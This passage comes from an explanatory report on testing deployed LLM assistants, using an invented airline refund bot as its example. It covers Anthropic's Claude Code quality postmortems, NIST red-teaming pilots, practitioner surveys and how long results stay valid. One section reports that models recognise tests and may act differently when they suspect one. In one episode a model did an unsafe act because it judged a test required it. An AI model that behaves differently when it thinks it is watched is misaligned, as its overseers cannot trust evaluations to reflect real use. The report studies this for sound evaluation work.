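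In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and gave slightly worse results. Anthropic told users how to change the setting, but most kept the default, and complaints continued. The company later called this the wrong trade-off.

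The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn. The model continued working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier edits.

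The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queues. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

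The third change added an instruction to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction.

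A single bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. A drop of about this size is also easy to miss, because the invented airline would need roughly 860 paired conversations to detect a three-point drop reliably.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

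Anthropic's internal tests showed a small loss of quality from the first of the three problems, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the company's internal evaluations and use caught none of them. That conclusion is fair for the second and third. With the first, Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, and more testing of the same kind would not have corrected that.

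InfoQ also describes an independent audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms they describe are consistent. Such behaviour can change before the pass rate does, so the airline could track how often its assistant reads the refund policy before it pays a refund.

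Anthropic based its remedies on these causes. More employees will use exactly the public version. For every change to the system prompt, the company will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and test individual lines. It will release changes that might reduce quality gradually, after a trial period. It also improved its automated code review tool. When it later ran this tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had access to the related code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

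The invented airline could have the same kind of bug. A customer may ask about a refund, leave to find a receipt and return two hours later, but a test script normally sends its messages within seconds of each other, so the airline should include some tests with long pauses.

### The infrastructure faults of 2025

Anthropic had similar problems the year before. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most probable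 next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. As in 2026, users noticed first, and their reports looked contradictory because different people had different problems.

One remedy in 2025 was to run evaluations continuously on production systems. That works for server faults, but the 2026 changes were in Claude Code itself and did not affect developers who used the models directly, so an evaluation that bypassed Claude Code could have passed throughout. The airline should therefore send some test conversations through the same website and app that customers use.

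### Comparing tests with use

Few published studies test the same application both in the laboratory and with ordinary users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a NIST pilot that did. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with red-teamers who tried to make the applications break the rules, and with field testers given a realistic goal but free to choose their own questions. Annotators judged the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

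NIST (2025) gives example scores for validity and reliability, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scores can't be compared between rows because each row has a different application and task. Within each row, the methods gave different results. The fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than field testing did, and the meal planner look much riskier. There were only eight fixed prompts for meals, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One asked for them "the more raw, the better", a request few field testers would have thought to make.

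Testers and annotators also disagreed about the same field tests. For the television application, the risk score was 5.00 based on the testers' questionnaires and 3.58 based on the annotators' labels. For the meal planner, the testers' risk score was the lower one, at 2.03 against 3.56. Someone planning dinner may not notice an unsuitable ingredient, just as an airline customer may not know that a refund is wrong.

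This was a pilot with small numbers, and NIST has not yet added measures of uncertainty to the scores. In these examples, each application's overall score is the worst of its three scores, so a good result from one method cannot offset a bad result from another.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the four-stage method mentioned earlier for combining several kinds of test. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An assessment uses a set of events and tools to produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the invented airline, the events might be a benchmark run, a red-team session and a canary release, each supplying data on correct refund decisions.

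The organisation states its objectives before choosing what to measure. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights supports this order because organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment, but not that it covered the right risk.

### How teams check deployed agents

In practice, many teams rely on people to check outputs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in full or pilot use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Because so few answered, the true share for human checking could be from about 57% to 86%.

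Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data and would have needed months to collect and label their own. Others customised the agent so much for each client that one set of tests would not work for all clients. All of these teams that used an LLM judge also had people review its work. At least two sent doubtful cases to experts, along with a random sample of the cases the judge rated with high confidence.

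Feedback can also come too late to be useful. One team's agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

The teams made up for limited testing by restricting what their agents could do. About two-thirds of the agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some could only read data, and others worked in a closed environment until their output had passed fixed checks. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first. One team kept an old model running alongside the new one because an upgrade could break its agent.

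Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so teams may now allow them more steps. The difficulty of getting prompt and accurate feedback depends less on the model, so it has probably changed less.

### When a model recognises a test

A test result may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

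A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily do so unprompted. In tests for deception and similar behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, depending on the tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found signs of recognition inside a model in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% of real conversations.

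It is much less clear how often recognizing a test changes the result. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests would underestimate the risk in use. But the difference may also have arisen because the more obviously dangerous tasks looked more like tests, and the researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on the outcome. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be right, but poured the liquid because it decided that the test probably required it.

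Models are less likely to recognize tests built from real traffic. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, all three measures of how often the model took a conversation for a test were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Realistic replays are harder to build for agents, because they also have to imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools for coding agents. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

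Developers can also measure how recognisable their own tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this that works with many existing benchmarks. More simply, the invented airline can compare the failure rate for each type of request in its tests with the rate in production. If the assistant does clearly worse in production, one possible cause is that it recognised the tests, but for something as routine as refunds, an outdated operational profile or a difference in the harness is more likely.

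### How long results last

Test results also expire. Queen and Zou gave each of their 50 findings a relative effect size, where 1 means that an effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means that it has gone. They fitted a trend across the 20 models and called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to 0.2 or below by the end of September 2026:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
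| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the findings no longer held, or had weakened substantially, within 15 months of publication. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invented citations, though some still did.

Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. Those that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgment. All 50 findings were widely cited. Developers may have worked hardest on well-known failures, so obscure ones could last longer. An expired finding can still hold for individual models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend.

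Much research tests models that are already old when the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median age of the tested model at publication was 474 days, or almost 16 months. The share of publications that tested a model at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026. Most of the publications were journal articles, which take longer to appear than preprints. The airline should therefore check which model a study tested before relying on its failure rate, whether high or low.

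The airline's own results expire too, and sometimes on a known date. In both of the worked examples by Hsu and colleagues, a profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also distinguish changes that cancel a profile from those that require only some tests to be repeated. The invented airline might use these rules:

| Event | What the airline does |
|---|---|
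| The provider replaces the model | Repeats every test and relabels a sample to check the LLM judge |
| An engineer changes a line of the prompt | Runs the old and new prompts on the same full set of conversations |
| The assistant gets a new tool | Tests what the tool allows, and repeats the tests for severe failures |
| The airline introduces a new type of ticket | Adds a row to the operational profile, with new tests |
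| A month passes without a known change | Reruns a fixed sample and compares it with the month's production figures |

Repeating all 19,400 refund tests every month would be excessive for an assistant that handles about 43,000 real refund conversations in that time. If the airline checks its accounts properly, those conversations provide more evidence about the failure rate than the tests would, and they come from its current customers.
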